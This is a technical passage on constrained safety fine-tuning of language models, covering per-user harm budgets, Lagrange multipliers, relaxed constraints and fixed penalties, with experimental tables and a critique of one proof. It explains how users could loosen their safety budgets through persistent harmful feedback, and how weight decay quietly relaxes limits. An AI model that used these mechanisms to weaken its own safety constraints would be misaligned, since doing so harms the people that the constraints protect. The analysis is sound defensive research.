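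An upper limit Λ on λ has the same effect as letting users exceed their budgets with a penalty of Λ per unit. Since λ is the rate at which a user's best attainable objective rises as the budget loosens, exceeding the budget improves the penalized objective only while λ is above Λ. The user's cost therefore rises until λ equals Λ. In effect, the limit gives users with large reward gaps a looser budget that nobody chose. A service that keeps an upper limit should record who reaches it and switch those users to a fallback.

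### Budgets that training can loosen

Some methods loosen constraints deliberately. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, fine-tune small language models under a separate constraint for each training example. They also let training loosen individual constraints at a charge. Their work is probably the closest published comparison between shared and separate multipliers, though the multipliers belong to examples instead of users. They compare four methods:

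| Method | Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None | One, chosen in advance |
| Average constraint | The average loss must stay below a limit | One, adjusted during training |
| Separate constraints | The loss on each example must stay below the limit | One for each example |
| Relaxed constraints | The loss on each example must stay below the limit plus a learned allowance u | One for each example |

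The last three methods use an augmented Lagrangian. The ordinary Lagrangian adds λv to the loss, where v is the amount by which an example exceeds its limit. The augmented version adds λv + a·v², where a is a positive constant. The quadratic term helps because neural networks make the problem non-convex, so the ordinary method can fail to find a solution even with the best multipliers. Once an example is more than λ/(2a) inside its limit, the added term becomes constant, so making that example safer no longer lowers the loss.

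The augmented method also makes training less sensitive to the step size of the multipliers. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to rank search results and scored it by the average of 1 divided by the correct passage's rank. The ordinary method scored 0.711 at its best step size and 0.488 at a step size a thousand times smaller. The augmented method stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 across a hundredfold range of step sizes. That would be useful for a service with a million multipliers, since no engineer could tune them one by one.

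The extra multipliers added almost no computation, because each is a single number that training needs only when its example comes up. A pass through the training data took about 910 seconds with separate constraints and 939 with an average constraint, a difference well within the variation between passes.

### The safety experiment

In the safety experiment, the researchers began with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that followed instructions but never refused harmful requests. The training objective kept the model close to its starting point on ordinary instructions. The constraints required a high probability of refusing each unsafe prompt and a low probability of refusing each safe one. The unsafe prompts covered violence, financial crime and privacy violations, and the researchers kept only those that all annotators labeled the same way.

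They measured helpfulness by how often GPT-5.1 chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's, correcting for length. They counted refusals on held-out unsafe prompts by looking for standard opening phrases, and measured harmlessness on another set of prompts with Dai and colleagues' unified cost model.

| Method | Preferred to starting model | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Harmless responses |
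|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Average constraint, loose | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average constraint, medium | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average constraint, strict | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Separate constraints | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, charge of 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, charge of 10 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Relaxed, charge of 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

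Separate constraints were about as safe as the strict average constraint and lost less helpfulness. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the strict average constraint's harmless rate as 78%, plus or minus 30 points. The evidence about the worst cases is stronger. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09 with separate constraints and 0.31 with an average constraint. In the ranking task, tightening the average constraint or raising the fixed penalty did little to reduce the largest violations.

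Relaxation greatly reduced safety for a small gain in helpfulness. As the charge fell to 5, refusals dropped from 99.8% to 21.0%, while the preference rate rose by less than five points. Hounie and colleagues describe the relaxed models as better than average constraints at higher refusal rates. At a charge of 20, the relaxed model was more helpful and refused more often than the model with the medium average constraint, but it gave fewer harmless responses on the other set of prompts (76.6% against 88.0%).

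Separate constraints do not always carry over to new prompts. When the researchers trained on a different safety dataset, the losses improved on training examples but barely changed on test examples. A multiplier for a training example has no direct effect on prompts outside the training data. A user's multiplier applies to that user's next prompt, but it can be wrong if the earlier prompts were different.

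### Who gains from a learned budget

Hounie and colleagues' charge is proportional to the square of the allowance. For users, let V(τ) be the best value of a user's objective under the budget τ. If training can raise the budget by u at a charge of κu², it should:

maximize V(τ + u) − κu²

The derivative of V is the multiplier λ, so at the optimum λ = 2κu, and therefore:

u = λ / (2κ)

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) reaches the same relation in a problem where each layer of a network must improve on the one before: a penalty of (b/2)·u² on the allowance u gives u = λ/b. Hounie and colleagues likewise note that a quadratic penalty gives the largest allowances where enforcing the constraints worsens the objective most.

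Personal budgets are therefore relaxed most for the users whose rewards conflict most with the constraint. The table shows the result for the three users, who all start with a budget of −0.8.

| Reward gap (g) | Harmful responses, no relaxation | κ = 20 | κ = 5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% | 14% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 40% |
| 6 | 10% | 15% | 27% | 73% |

Learned budgets therefore bring back some of the inequality that individual budgets were meant to remove. They also bring back the dependence on the unit of reward, so a user gets a looser budget just for answering more consistently.

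Users could also loosen their own budgets through feedback. Suppose a user starts choosing harmful responses more consistently, and their fitted gap rises from 2 to 6. Under a fixed budget, the service raises their multiplier from 2.10 to 4.10, which keeps the harmful rate at 10%. Under a learned budget with κ at 5, the harmful rate rises from 19% to 27%.

### The case for relaxation

Hounie and colleagues have good reason to allow relaxation, since a limit that must hold for every example may be too strict for a few whose labels are wrong or whose constraints conflict with the task. Without relaxation, the multipliers for those examples can grow indefinitely and distort the whole model. The learned allowance prevents this by adding a term that shrinks each multiplier in proportion to its size.

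Earlier work on resilient constrained learning makes a similar argument. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits a forecasting model's error at each future time step. If the limits are too strict, there may be no model parameters that satisfy them all, and it is hard to know beforehand what loosening any one limit would do. Learning how much to loosen each limit while training the model avoids having to guess these amounts in advance.

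Hounie and colleagues also prove that the relaxed problem on a finite training set has no duality gap under mild conditions, so solving for the multipliers gives the true optimum. The allowances ensure that the relaxed problem always has a solution, but the original problem needs an extra assumption because its constraints may be impossible to meet.

These arguments are convincing for training examples but apply less well to people. A mislabelled example has a high multiplier because of an error, and loosening its constraint does little harm. A user may have a high multiplier because they want harmful responses. The adviser on safer drug use also has a high multiplier, despite having no preference for harmful responses. With κ at 5, the adviser's harmful rate rises from 10% to 29%, close to the 27% for the user with a gap of 6. The learned budget cannot distinguish useful advice that the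 cost model scores wrongly from a strong preference for harm, because both produce a high multiplier.

A better use of the calculation is to find cases for review. A service could compute how much each user's constraint would be relaxed, keep the original budgets, and have someone check the cost model for errors in the cases with the largest values. That would keep most of the diagnostic value without rewarding users for pushing against their limits.

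Relaxation can also happen by accident through weight decay, a common setting that shrinks trained parameters towards zero. If an engineer stores the multipliers as ordinary parameters, the additive update becomes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(E[C] − τ − ω·λ))

Here η is the step size and ω is the decay strength. The update stops changing λ when expected cost exceeds the budget by ωλ, the same excess that a quadratic charge with κ = 1/(2ω) allows. Setting ω = 0.1 therefore produces the harmful rates in the κ = 5 column, although nobody decided to loosen any budget. Turning off weight decay for the multipliers prevents this.

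### Remedies and their costs

The remedy for unrepresentative data is to constrain every user's policy on a shared set of risky prompts. These prompts should have a separate constraint instead of being averaged with the user's own. Suppose they were averaged together, with half the prompts coming from the shared set and 5% of the user's own prompts also risky. About 52.5% of all the prompts would then be risky, so a budget that allows 10% harmful responses overall would allow up to 19% on the risky prompts. A separate constraint with the same budget keeps the limit on the shared prompts at 10%.

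The service could calculate one multiplier from the common prompts and one from the user's own, then apply the larger. The common prompts stop λ from falling during harmless months, while the user's prompts can still raise it for someone like the adviser. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to people who never send a risky prompt. It hardly affects a request for a recipe, where the likely answers all have similar costs, but it could make answers about medicine or crime fiction more cautious than the user's own record justifies.

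A floor on λ is simpler and speeds up recovery. With Safe RLHF's update and a floor of 0.5, λ returns to 1 in about nine updates when costs are 3 above the budget, however long the harmless period lasted. But a low floor gives little protection until λ recovers. At a floor of 1, the harmful rate on risky prompts is 12% for a user with a gap of 0, 50% for a gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 6. A floor high enough to protect the user with a gap of 6 would act as a strict shared multiplier for everyone else.

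In a system with a population budget and individual caps, a user's total penalty cannot fall below the shared λ, even when the personal part is zero. However, the shared λ falls as more harmless users join, so a service that relies on it as a floor would still need a fixed minimum.

Learned budgets need a different remedy, which is to prevent user feedback from changing them. A user's comparisons should train only that user's reward model, not the budget, the penalty for exceeding it or the shared cost model. This prevents users from loosening their constraints through more insistent feedback, but if the cost model misjudges answers that are useful to someone, nothing corrects the error automatically. The service needs a review process for such cases, which takes time, and reviewers also make mistakes.

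### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

A multiplier that never changes cannot drift. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected cost exceeds the budget:

maximize J_R − λ·max(0, E[C] − τ)

Here the penalty disappears once the model meets the budget, so a large λ does not by itself push the model to become safer than the budget requires. The ordinary objective R − λC with a fixed λ, by contrast, keeps rewarding the model for becoming safer after it has met the budget.

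The central theorem is that an optimal policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. The policy's reward is also at least as high as that of the best policy that meets the budget. The proof is by contradiction. If the optimal policy exceeded the budget by more than ε, its penalty would be greater than R_max and its total score would be negative. The policy that meets the budget incurs no penalty, so it would score higher than the optimal policy.

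The last step assumes that the policy within budget has a non-negative reward, but the theorem only bounds the reward's absolute value. Suppose a harmless response has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, while a harmful one has a reward of +1 and a cost of 1. Let the budget be 0 and ε be 0.8, so the theorem requires a λ of R_max/ε = 1.25. Switching from harmless to harmful responses gains 2 units of reward for a penalty of 1.25, so the optimal policy is always harmful and exceeds the budget by 1, which is more than ε. Doubling the requirement to 2·R_max/ε fixes the proof for rewards of either sign.

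The theorem also requires that some policy can meet the budget and that training finds the best one. It leaves out the KL penalty that the researchers add during training, and this penalty would require a larger λ. In their experiments, they chose λ by trial, without using R_max. "Certifiable" therefore describes an ideal version of the method more than the trained model.

Human evaluators compared the method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, it won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. The paper's summary claims about 60% on both. A separate test, with prompts from the researchers' own curated dataset, varied the cost model and the training objective independently, and people judged the responses:

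| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty helped with either cost model, but far more with the new one, a classifier trained on labels of safe and unsafe responses instead of comparisons. Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero just because other responses are safer. They found that Safe RLHF's cost model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe on 1,000 examples from its own test set. This is hard to reconcile with the 85.83% accuracy that Dai and colleagues report for their unified model, so the two teams may have tested different versions or used different thresholds.

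Choosing the penalty λ still takes judgement. When the researchers let λ vary between 3 and 10, more than half of the responses to hostile prompts remained unsafe by their cost model. With λ fixed at 30, every response counted as safe, but helpfulness dropped sharply.

### A fixed penalty for each user

Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each response. It also takes a single expectation over all users, so safe responses to some users can offset harmful ones to others, as with any population budget.

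Applying the penalty to each user's expected cost would prevent this:

maximize Eᵤ[Rᵤ] − β·KLᵤ − Λ·max(0, Eᵤ[C] − τ)

All users can share the same Λ here without ending up with different budgets. As with an upper limit on the multiplier, exceeding the budget is worthwhile only for a user whose optimal multiplier is above Λ. In the three-user example, the largest multiplier is 4.10. With Λ at 5, all three users get harmful responses exactly 10% of the time, and a user whose constraint is slack incurs no penalty. The service would not need to store personal multipliers, which could otherwise drift.

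No experiment has tested this version, and it requires knowing each user's expected cost. If training instead applies the penalty to each batch of ten responses, it penalizes a batch with two harmful responses even when the user's true rate is within the limit, and doesn't penalize a batch with one or none even when the true rate is too high. Minimizing the average penalty over such batches gives harmful rates of about 4%, 7% and 15% for reward gaps of 0, 2 and 6, so the harmful rate again depends on reward, this time because of sampling noise.

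Larger batches bring the three rates back towards 10%, but they take longer to fill from a single user's prompts. The penalty would then respond late when those prompts change, much as a personal multiplier does after a long harmless period. For a user who sends few risky prompts, the common set is again the practical source of data, but the limit then holds for the prompts in that set instead of the user's own.
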